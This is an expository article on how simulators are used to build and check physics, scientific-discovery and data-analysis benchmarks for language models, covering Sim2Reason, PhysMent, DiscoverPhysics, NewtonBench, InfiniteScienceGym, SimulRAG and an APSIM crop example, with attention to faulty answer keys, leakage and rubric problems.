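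To see how this works, take a 5 kg cart on a smooth, level track. A string runs from the cart over a pulley to a hanging 2 kg weight, and a 3 kg box sits on top of the cart. The question asks for the cart's acceleration. Whether it survives depends on the friction between the box and the cart (accelerations are in m/s²):

| Friction | Original | Box glued to cart | Box removed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
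| Strong, no slipping | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.80 | Discarded |
| None | 2.80 | 1.96 | 2.80 | Discarded |
| Weak (coefficient 0.1) | 2.38 | 1.96 | 2.80 | Kept |

A model can treat the box and the cart as one object if friction is strong, and can ignore the box if there is no friction. If friction is weak, the model has to calculate how the box slips and how much it drags on the cart.

The same test should catch questions that give away their own answers. For example, mass is one of the recorded quantities, but the description already states the masses. Removing another part of the scene doesn't change a block's mass, so the program would discard a question that asks for it.

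The questions the program keeps are a poor test of whether a model can recognise when a simplification is justified. In the first row, for example, treating the box and cart as one object is correct, and a good physicist would do it after checking that the box can't slip. The program discards this question because a model that never checked for slipping would get the same answer.

The filter also has to treat answers within the marking tolerance as unchanged, or it can keep questions that a model could get right by taking a shortcut. Sim2Reason accepts any response within 5% of the recorded value. If the box in the last row weighed only 0.5 kg, the cart would accelerate at 2.73 m/s², compared with 2.62 with the box glued on and 2.80 without it. Both shortcut answers are within 5% of 2.73, so a model that gave either one would still get full marks.

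Removing one entity at a time can miss shortcuts as well. Suppose equal weights pull the cart in opposite directions, so it stays still. Removing either weight makes the cart move, which suggests that both matter. But a model that ignored both would correctly answer that the cart doesn't move.

### Adding new kinds of scene

The scene language can only express arrangements that someone has added support for. To test whether a language model could extend it, Prabhudesai and colleagues chose three competition problems that the scene language couldn't yet express. They had a model build each one twice, first by writing MuJoCo code directly and then by adding new entities to the scene language. Writing the code directly worked for one problem. In the other two, the model misjudged positions, set up joints wrongly or left out components. Extending the scene language worked for all three, with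 minor corrections.

For one problem about pulleys and springs, the model created a new type of movable pulley and a spring fixed at one end, and wrote a sentence describing each. This is encouraging because later scenes could reuse both parts. But three problems is a very small sample, and a person still had to notice that corrections were needed.

*K2-Horizon* describes a more automated process for producing training tasks. One AI agent reads a technical document and designs the possible actions, the observations and the scoring rules, and another writes the simulator. The developers check that each simulator behaves consistently and doesn't reveal hidden values, but a simulator with a wrong equation can pass both checks.

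The method also works with images and fluids. *Synthetic Physics as Supervision* uses 14,597 simulated scenes, some with fluids, to train a model that takes images as well as text. The answers come directly from the simulator's state.

### Letting the model run the experiment

In Sim2Reason, the model has to predict the outcome from a description of the scene, without access to the simulator. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lets the model experiment before it answers. Its 105 mechanics scenes, also in MuJoCo, leave out information that the model is supposed to discover. In one scene, it has to identify a hollow sphere from the way it rolls. The model has 26 tools, including ones for applying a force, moving the simulation forward and reading an object's velocity. It works in rounds and sees the results of each one before choosing what to do next. It can submit only one answer,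 and it fails the scene if it runs out of rounds before doing so.

Letting the model run the simulator changes what a question measures. In a worked example from its instructions, the model has to find the velocity of a falling ball after half a second. It lifts the ball, runs the simulation for half a second and reads off −4.9, without needing to know anything about gravity. As a numeric question in Sim2Reason, the same problem would test whether the model can calculate the velocity itself.

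The harder scenes in PhysMent test whether a model can plan a series of measurements. To find a coefficient of friction, it may have to keep changing the angle of a ramp until a block starts to slide. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 80.6% of the basic scenes that involve one physical concept and need only a few steps, but only 36.7% of the one-concept scenes where later steps depend on earlier results. Extra rounds helped some models much more than others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 29.5% of all scenes with five rounds and 66.7% with twenty, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50%.

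Some of the recorded failures, however, are faults in the test. Chan and colleagues write that the physics engine verifies the answers, "not a human-authored key", but each scene has a stored answer in a file, and that answer sometimes disagrees with the simulator. In one scene, the model has to find out which of two blocks travels further after the same push. Moonshot's Kimi K-2.5 measured 4.001 metres for the high-friction block and 0.100 metres for the low-friction one. It noticed that this made no physical sense but based its answer on the measurement, and the checker marked it wrong. Chan and colleagues trace the result to incorrect friction values in the scene's code, yet they present it as an example of model failure.

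In another scene, the question gives the mass of a spinning disc as 2 kg, but the simulator reports 3.14 kg. GPT-5.5 used the simulator's figure and calculated an energy of 19.6 joules. The stored answer, based on 2 kg, is 12.5 joules. A third question asks which of two ropes is under more tension, but the stored answer is the number of the heavier mass instead of the number of a rope. The model chose the right rope but got no credit.

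Sim2Reason reads the answer key for numeric questions from the simulator, but doing so here would not have fixed the first two scenes. The key would have listed the high-friction block as the one that travels further, and given the energy of a disc heavier than the one in the question. The key can be right only if the simulator runs the system that the question describes.

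## Simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours

The mechanics questions described so far follow ordinary physics. A model that knows Newton's second law can handle any new pair of masses on our pulley, so its score shows little about whether it could have found that law. Some evaluators therefore change the law and have the model find the new one by running experiments in a simulator.

Suppose gravity weakened with distance r as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². If we moved two objects four times as far apart, a model that applied Newton's law from memory would predict that the force falls to a sixteenth. In the simulator, it would fall only to an eighth, because 4^1.5 = 8. The model could calculate an exponent from the forces at the two distances, but that exponent would be meaningful only if the force followed a power of distance.

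### The worlds of DiscoverPhysics

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built 22 simulated worlds, 11 public and 11 private, most of them with unfamiliar laws of motion. The simulator computes the force on particle i from particle j in this general form:

F_{i←j} = F_mag(r_ij, q_i, q_j, t) r̂_ij

Here F_mag is the strength of the force, r_ij is the distance between the particles, r̂_ij is a unit vector along the line joining them, t is time, and q_i stands for the charges of particle i. In physics, a charge is any property that determines how strongly a particle takes part in an interaction, so mass is the charge for gravity.

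In our world, an object's mass determines both how strongly it pulls on other things and how strongly they pull on it. DiscoverPhysics separates these roles by giving each particle i a source charge s_i, for the force it exerts, and a response charge c_i, for the force it feels. For example, suppose the force on particle i from particle j at distance r has strength c_i s_j / r. If particle A has s = 5 and c = 0, and particle B has s = 0 and c = 1, then A pulls B with a force of 5/r, but B doesn't pull A. This breaks Newton's third law, which requires the two forces to be equal and opposite.

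A force can change during an experiment because the formula includes the time t. In the "oscillator" world, the force is proportional to cos(πt/2), so the source attracts a particle until t = 1, repels it until t = 3, and then attracts it again. The "dark matter" world has 10 invisible sources among 20 visible particles. The "ether" world adds a constant push in one direction that doesn't come from any particle, so the formula above doesn't cover it. One of the public worlds is less exotic, with a simple inverse-square attraction.

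The model has a fixed number of rounds, up to 16 in the published examples. In each round it places test particles, sets their starting velocities and, in some worlds, their charges, and chooses the measurement times. The simulator returns the particles' positions and velocities at those times, with random noise added to the positions at 5% of the variation in the particles' paths. The model can also propose a law and have a tool fit its constants to the data.

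At the end, the model submits a short explanation and a Python function that predicts how particles move. To pass, it must meet two conditions:

- **Prediction.** The function predicts the paths of particles that the model hasn't seen, without noise. The mean squared error, divided by the variance of the true paths, must be below 0.1.
- **Explanation.** A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, compares the explanation with a rubric written by people. The score must be at least 0.9 out of 1.

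The first threshold applies to squared distances. Wiemann and colleagues describe it as a 10% error, but a typical error in position can be as large as √0.1, or about 32%, of the typical spread.

The rubric for the "Yukawa" world illustrates the second condition. In this world, the force fades exponentially beyond a distance of about 2. For full marks, the explanation must identify this fading, put its length scale between roughly 1 and 4, and correctly describe the roles of the two particles' properties. DeepSeek's R1 instead fitted a force proportional to 1/r^1.5 and scored 0.3.

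### Predicting well and explaining well

Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models, with five attempts at each world:

| Model | Mean explanation score | Normalised error | Passed in one attempt (%) | Passed within five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
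| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 made the best predictions, but Opus 4.7 had the highest explanation score and passed 11 of the 22 worlds within five attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-5.5. Their explanation scores are too close to show much, since each has a standard error of 0.03. Comparing results at different round limits is more informative. Beyond four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not, while Opus 4.7 improved at both. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants. The judge is a Claude model and could favour Opus, but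 it gave GPT-5.5 the higher explanation scores at two, four and eight rounds.

Some of the gap between prediction and explanation comes from the rubrics. In one public world, Qwen3.5 described an inverse-square force and predicted the motion almost perfectly, but its explanation scored only 0.5. The rubric called for a "fractional Laplacian", a mathematical operator from which the force can be derived. In two dimensions, that operator with power one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or 0.159. Wiemann and colleagues give the same constant for this world, and Qwen3.5 fitted 0.170. It seems to have found the right force and lost half the marks because it didn't name the operator.

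Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, checked whether the permitted experiments can provide enough evidence for the explanations the rubrics require. In two public worlds, the top explanation grade depends on a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. All 15 accurate predictors in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where experiments could provide that evidence.

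A model can also find the correct law but fail at prediction. In the inverse-square world, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the correct force but failed when a test particle passed straight through the source, where the formula gives an infinite force. The benchmark's simulator limits the force at very short distances. One run left out such a limit, which flung the particle far away, and another used a different limit. These failures are evidence about the model's numerical methods more than about its ability to find laws.

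Other failures are better evidence of weak experimentation. In one run, Opus 4.7 noticed that velocities in the oscillator world rose and fell, so it measured over a longer period and solved the world. In another run, it measured over shorter and shorter times and concluded that the force was constant in time. At t = 0.2 the force has weakened by only 5%, so its measurements could hardly have shown the change. In the dark matter world, neither of the two leading models proposed hidden sources. Opus once measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

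Later papers report higher scores. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a procedure for maintaining several competing explanations and choosing experiments to separate them. Its pass rate on a single attempt rose from 7.3% to 56.4%, and its pass rate within five attempts rose from 27.3% to 63.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the paper appears to have used only the 11 public worlds (all of its five-attempt scores are multiples of one eleventh). Leaked training data can't easily explain the gain, since GPT-5.5 was the model both with and without the procedure. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses only three public worlds and also reports results with a lower explanation threshold of 0.75.

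### Fresh data, fixed answers

Each run of DiscoverPhysics produces new data, because the model designs its own experiments and the noise is random. But the answer stays the same because, as *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* points out, each world's law is fixed and the seed changes only the noise. In Sim2Reason, by contrast, a new seed can produce a new scene with a new answer.

A model that had memorised a world's law could therefore run a few experiments for show and recite it. The paper describes the 11 public laws and prints sample solutions. The set-up can also help reveal the law. Only two public worlds, "ether" and "Hubble", have a heavy central particle with a ring of 20 others around it. The ether pushes everything in the same direction, while the Hubble world pushes particles outwards from the centre. A model that remembered this could tell them apart with one experiment.

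That is why Wiemann and colleagues keep half of the worlds private and hide those worlds' names in the published results. Other researchers can request access to the private worlds, so keeping them secret also depends on whoever is given access.

A program could instead invent a new law for each run. The easy way is to keep a familiar formula and draw its exponent at random. But once a model has identified the type of formula, it only has to find one number, so the test is almost the same as changing the numbers in a template. More surprising laws take more work, because somebody has to check that experiments can reveal them and write a rubric for grading the explanation.

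*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LongChang, a system in which one language model designs scenes with altered laws, automated tests compare the simulated behaviour with each stated law, and another language model reviews the results. This can supply fresh answers as well as fresh data, but the answers are only as reliable as the tests and the reviewing model.

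### What a remembered formula is worth

Other benchmarks stay closer to known science, and they differ in how much credit a model can get by recalling a formula.

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 existing physics problems into simulations without altering their laws, so a model can earn full marks by recalling a formula. The prompt has four levels, each revealing less than the last. Level 1 describes the situation and gives each variable's meaning and usual name, such as m for mass. Level 2 removes the description, level 3 also removes the meanings, and level 4 replaces the names with labels such as var_1. The model can run up to 100 experiments before giving its equation, which counts as correct if either an algebra program or a judge model finds it equivalent to the stored one.

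The success rate fell from 66.0% at level 1 to 30.9% at level 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 62.9% to 27.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The drop is hard to interpret because a description can help a model either derive the law or recognise a problem it has seen before. Models also solved some problems at level 3 or 4 that they failed at level 1 or 2, where they had more information.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds SciLaws-Parallel starting from 118 research problems in six disciplines. For each problem, language models propose changes to the structure of a published formula. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake might gain a term for the energy that seismic waves lose as they travel. A program then fits the new law's constants to real measurements and builds a simulator around it. The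 simulator's noise comes from the differences between the law and the real data, and is reduced where it would obscure the law. The variables and their ranges therefore stay realistic, while part of the law is new. SciLaws-Parallel gives half marks for the familiar part.

The model starts with no data and can request up to ten batches of measurements. A judge model then compares the law it proposes with the hidden one. Finding the published form earns 0.5, adding most of the new terms earns 0.75, and finding the complete structure earns 1. GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, but 12 of the other 13 models scored between 42% and 59%, close to the 50% they would get by finding only the published form every time.

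Huang and colleagues also asked the models to write down each published formula from a list of its variables alone. All 14 models could recall 11 of the formulas, and none could recall 46 others. In the simulator, models recovered the published form in 92% of attempts on the 11 recalled formulas and 61% on the 46 others, but they recovered the complete altered law in only 12–13% of attempts on either set. Remembering the published formula helped models find the published form but apparently not the new terms. In a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, every model found the published form but none found the complete altered law.

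In NewtonBench, submitting the original formula earns no credit for recovering the law. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered 12 well-known laws to make 108 new ones at three levels of difficulty. Here is one sequence for the gravitational force between masses m₁ and m₂, where G′ is a new constant:

| Version | Law |
|---|---|
| Original | Gm₁m₂/r² |
| Easy | G′m₁m₂/r^1.5 |
| Medium | G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 |
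| Hard | G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 |

The variables stay the same, and the units of the constant change to keep the equation dimensionally consistent. Wiemann and colleagues describe NewtonBench as shifting the parameters of known laws while keeping the type of formula. That description fits the easy version, but replacing a product of masses with a sum changes the formula itself.

Each law appears in three experimental systems, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the model chooses the inputs and receives the law's output directly. In the others, it receives only the result of further calculations. For example, it may have to find how the speed of sound depends on the properties of a gas by measuring only the time an echo takes to return from a wall. It must first calculate the speed from that time, using the relation between speed, distance and time given in the prompt.

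The main score is the share of laws for which a judge model rates the submitted equation as equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of physical constants such as G′. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 98.3% of cases. A separate score measures prediction error on a logarithmic scale, because the quantities can differ greatly in size. GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the laws overall, but only 40.3% of the hardest laws in the most complex systems. Noise at a level of only 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12–16%.

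The NewtonBench paper lists the altered laws, so the benchmark has the same leakage problem as the public half of DiscoverPhysics. Protocols can also change between papers. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses all 324 tasks but has Gemini 4 Argon as the judge, so small differences from the original scores may come from the change of judge.

### Science or puzzle-solving

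A critic could object that these tests are puzzles rather than science, since nobody needs to know how gravity would behave if it depended on the sum of the masses. The tests may also penalise good scientific habits. A physicist who measures an acceleration 6.7 times too large should usually suspect the equipment first, but Opus 4.7 failed the dark matter world because it explained away such a result.

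Wiemann and colleagues reply that ordinary physics questions can't separate reasoning from recall, and that breakthroughs often depend on noticing a hidden variable or giving up an accepted idea. Some of their worlds resemble real scientific problems, including the search for dark matter. They concede that the worlds are small, designed by people and lacking in realistic instrument faults. They also warn that training a model to do better on DiscoverPhysics might not make it better at scientific discovery in general.

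Zheng and colleagues argue that isolating variables to derive a mathematical relationship is the same process in every science, and that NewtonBench is therefore a "robust indicator" of a model's potential for discovery. They don't compare NewtonBench scores with success in real research.

Some failures in altered worlds would matter in any kind of research, such as failing to apply a law that the model has just identified. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a world in which one rate of exponential decay governs four very different kinds of process. None of the 15 trials, five for each of three models, met all the requirements. Typically, a model correctly named the decay law but then calculated its answer with an ordinary physics formula.

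The objection is stronger against how these benchmarks assign the task. Part of science is noticing that something needs explaining, without imagining anomalies, and an assigned task mostly leaves this out. DiscoverPhysics, for example, tells the model to look for laws and warns that they may differ from ours. LongChang lets the model explore a room freely, with no task and no warning that anything is unusual. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. When Yang and colleagues gave Astra a task and a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. In a control room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of all reports for claiming false anomalies or offering unsupported explanations.

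Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether scores in altered worlds predict performance on real problems, because they tested the same models on real and altered versions of each problem. In the real version, a model tries to predict held-out scientific data better than published formulas do. Across the 14 models, average scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.83. This could be because altered worlds measure a useful scientific ability, or because some models are better at everything. Across problems, GPT-6's two scores had a correlation of only 0.06. A high average in altered worlds is therefore some evidence that a model will also do well on real data, but success on one altered problem is almost no help in predicting how the model will do on the real version.

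## Questions fitted to a particular place or dataset

The altered worlds of the previous section change the laws of physics so that remembered physics is not enough. An evaluator can get a similar effect under ordinary laws by asking a context-specific question, whose answer depends on supplied local facts or on the files of one particular study. General knowledge is enough to answer "How does nitrogen affect maize?", but working out which of two fertiliser plans would have produced more maize on a certain field in 2019 also requires knowing the field's soil and that year's weather.

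We can check whether a question is context-specific by keeping the wording, swapping the facts and seeing whether the right answer changes. If one fertiliser plan is best on every soil and in every year, a model can pick it from general knowledge without using the data.

### A research project from a seed

For their benchmark *InfiniteScienceGym* (April 2026), Bentham and Srikumar generate the data files of research projects that never took place and ask models questions about them. One of their reasons for inventing the data is that journals favour clean, positive findings, so tests built from published studies contain few cases where the right conclusion is that the data can't answer the question.

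Each project is a repository, meaning a set of folders with data files and a short description. Its contents depend on a seed. Seed 118, for example, produces a study of yeast strains for making ethanol, in four steps:

1. **Topic.** The program draws a subject at random from a list of 780 specialities in 22 fields.
2. **Project.** A small language model, Qwen3 4B, proposes titles and writes a plan for one of them, with a hypothesis, variables and possible confounders.
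3. **Folders.** The language model decides which experimental conditions to record in the names of folders and files. One file for seed 118 is called "2-pH_4.0.jsonl" and lies inside a folder called "gphase_early", so it holds data from run 2, at pH 4, in the early growth phase.
4. **Columns.** The language model chooses the columns in each file. For conditions such as temperature, it sets the possible values and their probabilities. For measured results, it writes short Python functions that calculate each value from the conditions and add random noise.

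The program fills in a file only when someone opens it. It converts the file's path into a second seed, so nobody has to store the data. People can rebuild the same repository only if they all run the language model in exactly the same way, because a single different word in step 2 could change everything after it.

Experts found the repositories plausible overall, but the numbers don't have to follow real biology. According to a comment in the function for the yeast's glucose consumption, the rate should peak at about 30°C and then decline, but the formula below it multiplies the rate by 1.0 at 30°C and by 1.71 at 35°C. This doesn't make the answer key wrong, because the questions are about the numbers in the files. It may even make the test stricter, since a model relying on its knowledge of yeast would predict a different pattern.

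### Questions with and without answers

A separate program writes the questions. It samples some conditions, puts them into a template and applies the same conditions to the data to compute the answer. To answer one question about the yeast study, a model has to use the file names to find the files from run 4 on 28 May 2025 at pH 4, 5 or 6. It then has to keep only the rows with a temperature of 35°C and a biomass between 0.17 and 0.465, and calculate the median amount of leftover glucose.

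The program also has a record of how every column was produced, so it can write questions that have no answer. The glucose question would have none if no file or row met the conditions, or if the column held categories such as "low" and "high", for which the program defines no median. The program can establish either fact with certainty, whereas for real studies a person would have to judge whether the data were sufficient. Bentham and Srikumar also list missing variables, unmeasured confounders and too little statistical power as possible reasons, but they spell out only the two simpler cases.

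These simpler cases produce obvious signs. A filter that matches nothing returns an empty table, and a calculation on the wrong type of data often produces an error. Every prompt also includes an instruction to reply "not possible" if the question seems to have no answer. Noticing unprompted that a study left out an important measurement is harder. Bentham and Srikumar acknowledge that their idea of an unanswerable question is narrower than the uncertainty scientists face in practice.

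### How the models did

The test has 500 questions, sampled from 15,988 about the first 500 repositories. Of the test questions, 361 have an answer and 139 don't. Bentham and Srikumar tested two proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and three smaller open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 4B. All five could list folders, read files and run Python code.

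The best accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 27.8% for answering "not possible" to every question. The first version of the paper gave a best accuracy of 44.8%, averaged over four wordings of each question.

Precision and recall measure how well a model recognises unanswerable questions. Precision is the share of its "not possible" replies that are right, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it identifies. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored between 80% and 83% on both. The open-weight models had high precision but low recall, meaning they tended to answer questions that had no answer.

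The two best models seem to lose more points on questions with answers than on unanswerable questions, which Bentham and Srikumar call a clear weakness of all the models. A model that identifies 80–83% of the unanswerable questions gets 22 or 23 percentage points of its total score from them. If its total is 49.2%, the other 26 or 27 points come from questions with answers. These make up 72.2% of the test, so the model answers about 37% of them correctly. Few of its errors on these questions can come from declining to answer, because its precision is above 80%. Most must come from choosing the wrong files or rows, calculating the wrong thing or giving the result in a form that the checker rejects.

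Gemma 3 made one such error on a question that asks how many rows of data a file contains. It read the whole file into its prompt, estimated the number from the text and answered 157, but the correct answer is 163. GPT-5.4 looked at the first 40 lines and then wrote a short program to count the rows. Across the test, accuracy rose with how often a model used its tools, but not with how much text it processed. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy and used the least text, about 24,000 tokens per question.

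GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 date from early 2026, and newer models would probably do better on InfiniteScienceGym, but no later scores seem to have appeared. Newer models have been tested on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a set of 70 tasks from scientists' own work. GPT-6 Astra completed 68.1% of them and Opus 5.5 completed 63.3%; both models came out in September 2026. Because the tasks are different, these figures don't show how either model would score on InfiniteScienceGym.

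### When rewording changes the question

The template questions are precise but sound unnatural, with conditions such as "cstr" is "0.0". Bentham and Srikumar therefore had three language models rewrite each question as a researcher might ask it, using the hidden project plan to explain the abbreviations. The stored answer stayed the same, which is safe only if the rewritten question means the same as the original.

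One tested model's accuracy fell from 43.7% on the template wording to 27.8% when Gemma 3 27B had rewritten the questions. Taken alone, this looks like evidence that the model is easily confused by natural language. But Bentham and Srikumar also checked 50 of the questions by hand, comparing each rewritten version with the original:

| Model that rewrote the questions | Same meaning | Unambiguous | Fluent |
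|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |

Gemma changed the meaning of 38% of the questions it rewrote. If the tested model got all of those questions wrong and kept its 43.7% accuracy on the rest, it would score 43.7% × 0.62, or 27.1%, close to the 27.8% it actually scored. Bad rewriting could therefore explain nearly all of the drop, though this calculation is rough because 50 questions is a small sample and a question can change meaning but keep its answer.

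The published examples show how the meaning gets lost. One template selects cases where some oscillations die out within 269.3 seconds, but Qwen3's version selects cases where they don't. Another template asks whether a chi-square test at the 0.01 level shows a relationship between two variables. Gemma's version leaves out the test's name, so a model could choose a different test and reach a different conclusion. Both versions are fluent, and someone reading them without the originals would probably not notice anything wrong.

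Errors like these do most harm to models that would otherwise have answered correctly. Bentham and Srikumar measured how consistently each model was right or wrong across the template and rewritten versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With Gemma's wording, Gemma scored 0.85 and Qwen3 0.83, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 and Opus 4.6 0.48. This may be partly because the weaker models answered many questions wrongly in both forms. From these figures alone, an evaluator might conclude that the stronger models are less robust to rewording.

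Bentham and Srikumar recommend treating results from the Gemma and Qwen3 versions with caution. The GPT-OSS versions are much safer, but if 4% of them change the meaning, about 20 questions in a 500-question test won't match their answers.

### Climate, influenza and traffic

Context-specific questions can also draw on simulators of real systems. Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *SimulRAG*, present a method that helps language models answer scientific questions by running a simulator. To test it, they made 1,000 questions about climate, 1,000 about influenza in the United States and 200 about city traffic. Here is one of each:

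| Subject | Facts in the question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | The city of Chaiwu in 1994 and 2041, under a high-emissions scenario with CO₂ emissions 47.31% higher and methane emissions 36.46% higher | Warming of 1.08°C |
| Influenza | North Carolina and Massachusetts, a season starting on 4 October 2022, a basic reproduction number of 2.6, moderate seasonality and 10% prior immunity | Hospitalisations peak at a median of about 11,941 after 5.4 weeks |
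| Traffic | A main road loses one of its two lanes to cyclists, and its speed limit falls by 26% | Travel time rises by 15.68% and CO₂ emissions fall by 14.91% |

(The basic reproduction number is how many people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune.)

To make a question, a language model first reads the simulator's handbook and writes a template that links the simulator's inputs to its outputs. A program then samples plausible inputs, runs the simulator and fills in the template. Finally, the language model turns the result into an open-ended question and writes a reference answer using only evidence from the simulator.

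The traffic question leaves out the road network and the amount of traffic, so nobody could work out 15.68% from the question alone. Xu and colleagues give the tested systems access to the simulator, which contains the missing facts. The question therefore mainly tests whether a system can turn a description into the right simulator settings and interpret the output.

Some of the traffic questions also fail the test of swapping the facts. Four of the five published examples give the same fall in the time vehicles spend idling, 93.1%. All four involve a "green wave", a change to the traffic lights that keeps vehicles moving along the main road, but they differ in other ways that should affect idling. In one, a concert adds 22% more traffic, and in another, tolls remove 31%. The idling figure in these examples seems to depend only on the traffic lights, so a system that had seen one of the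 answers could repeat it for the others. The filter in Sim2Reason, which removes parts of a scene and checks whether the answer changes, would probably have rejected the idling part of these questions.

The reference answers also go beyond what the simulator computed. The language model that wrote the answer about the narrowed road added that the change makes the area friendlier to pedestrians and cyclists, which may well be true, but the simulator didn't compute it. On average, a reference answer about traffic contains 7.8 claims, of which only 2.0 are quantitative. The averages are 3.6 and 1.1 for climate, and 5.3 and 3.2 for influenza.

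A descriptive claim can still be checked if the question defines its terms. The question about Chaiwu defines a change of 1°C or more as "significant", so the label follows from the number. The influenza examples don't define their terms. One reference answer describes a peak of 999 hospitalisations as "very high", and another describes a peak of 11,941 as "exceptionally high". An answer that called the first peak moderate would contradict the reference answer but still be consistent with the simulator's output.

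### Splitting a long answer into claims

An answer to one of these questions may run to a whole paragraph, with some parts right and others wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore break it into claims that can each be true or false. Their method for producing better answers has five steps:

1. A language model answers the question five times without using the simulator.
2. It splits the answers into single claims and merges the duplicates.
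3. Another language model, GPT-4o, reads the simulator's handbook and decides which claims the simulator could check.
4. The method runs the simulator and corrects checkable claims that have little support among the five answers.
5. A language model combines the claims that have enough support into a final answer.

In the traffic example, the simulator can check the claim that travel time rises by 15.68%, but not the claim that the street becomes more pleasant. On average, step 3 set aside 34.5% of the claims about climate, 41% of those about influenza and 50.4% of those about traffic. A human check confirmed that the simulator could not check most of these claims. So a simulator may be unable to check a third to a half of a model's answer, even when the question came from that simulator.

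This limits how far marking can be automated. When Xu and colleagues compared their method with others, a judge model marked the claims related to the simulator against the reference answers, and PhD students in the relevant fields had to mark the rest.

### A worked example with a crop model

A narrower question avoids most of these problems. APSIM simulates crop growth using the soil, the daily weather and the farmer's actions. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to improve farming advice, not to test language models. A language model proposes a plan for growing maize in Mandya, a dry region of southern India. APSIM returns the grain yield and shows when the crop was short of water or nitrogen, and the language model revises its plan.

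The results show why local facts matter. The standard advice for the region is to sow in mid-June. In a simulation of the 2019 drought, following that advice produced 7,022 kg of grain per hectare. One of the revised plans produced 8,825 kg by sowing earlier, on 15 May, so that the crop finished growing before the worst of the drought.

Balasubramaniam and colleagues did not turn the simulator into a test, but an evaluator could do so as follows:

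1. Fix the soil (Mandya's red sandy soil), the sowing date (15 June) and the daily weather for one year between 2015 and 2024.
2. Choose two fertiliser plans with the same total amount of nitrogen. Plan A applies 120 kg per hectare at sowing. Plan B applies 40 kg at sowing, 40 kg after 30 days and 40 kg after 60 days.
3. Run APSIM once for each plan, keeping everything else the same, and store the plan with the higher yield as the answer.
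4. Give the model the soil data, the weather record and both plans, and ask which plan yields more.

Suppose plan B gives the higher yield in a wet year, 8,300 kg against 7,900 kg (invented figures). A model could answer correctly without reading the weather record, because textbooks often recommend applying nitrogen in several doses on sandy soil, where heavy rain can wash it out before the crop uses it.

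The evaluator can check whether the question depends on local facts by running the same two plans through all ten years. If plan B wins every time, the question tests general knowledge. If plan A wins in four years, perhaps because plan B's later doses fell on dry soil, the weather matters. But a model that always chose plan B would get 60% of the questions right. The evaluator could instead pair a year that plan A wins with a year that plan B wins, and give credit only if the model gets both right. Always choosing plan B would then score 0%, and guessing at random would score 25%.

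The question's wording must also match the simulation. Urea, a common fertiliser, is only 46% nitrogen. If the question specifies "120 kg of urea" but the simulator applies 120 kg of nitrogen, the model being tested will work from about 55 kg of nitrogen, while the answer key will be based on 120 kg.

The doses also need an upper limit. Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agri-SCHOLAR*, the successor to Agri-SAGE, that unrealistically large amounts of nitrogen can inflate the simulated yield. An evaluator who sampled doses without a limit could end up marking as correct a plan that no sensible farmer would follow. Very small differences in yield are also risky, because a minor adjustment to the simulator might change which plan comes out ahead, and APSIM's yields are only estimates of what a real field would produce.

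Finally, the question above tests whether a model can work out the consequences of known weather, which is different from giving advice. It uses the weather of the entire season, as Agri-SAGE does when refining its plans, and Charan and colleagues point out that no farmer knows this at sowing time. To test advice, the evaluator would have to hide the later weather. The plan with the highest yield that year might then not have been the best choice, so a fairer answer key would list the plan with the highest average yield over many possible seasons.

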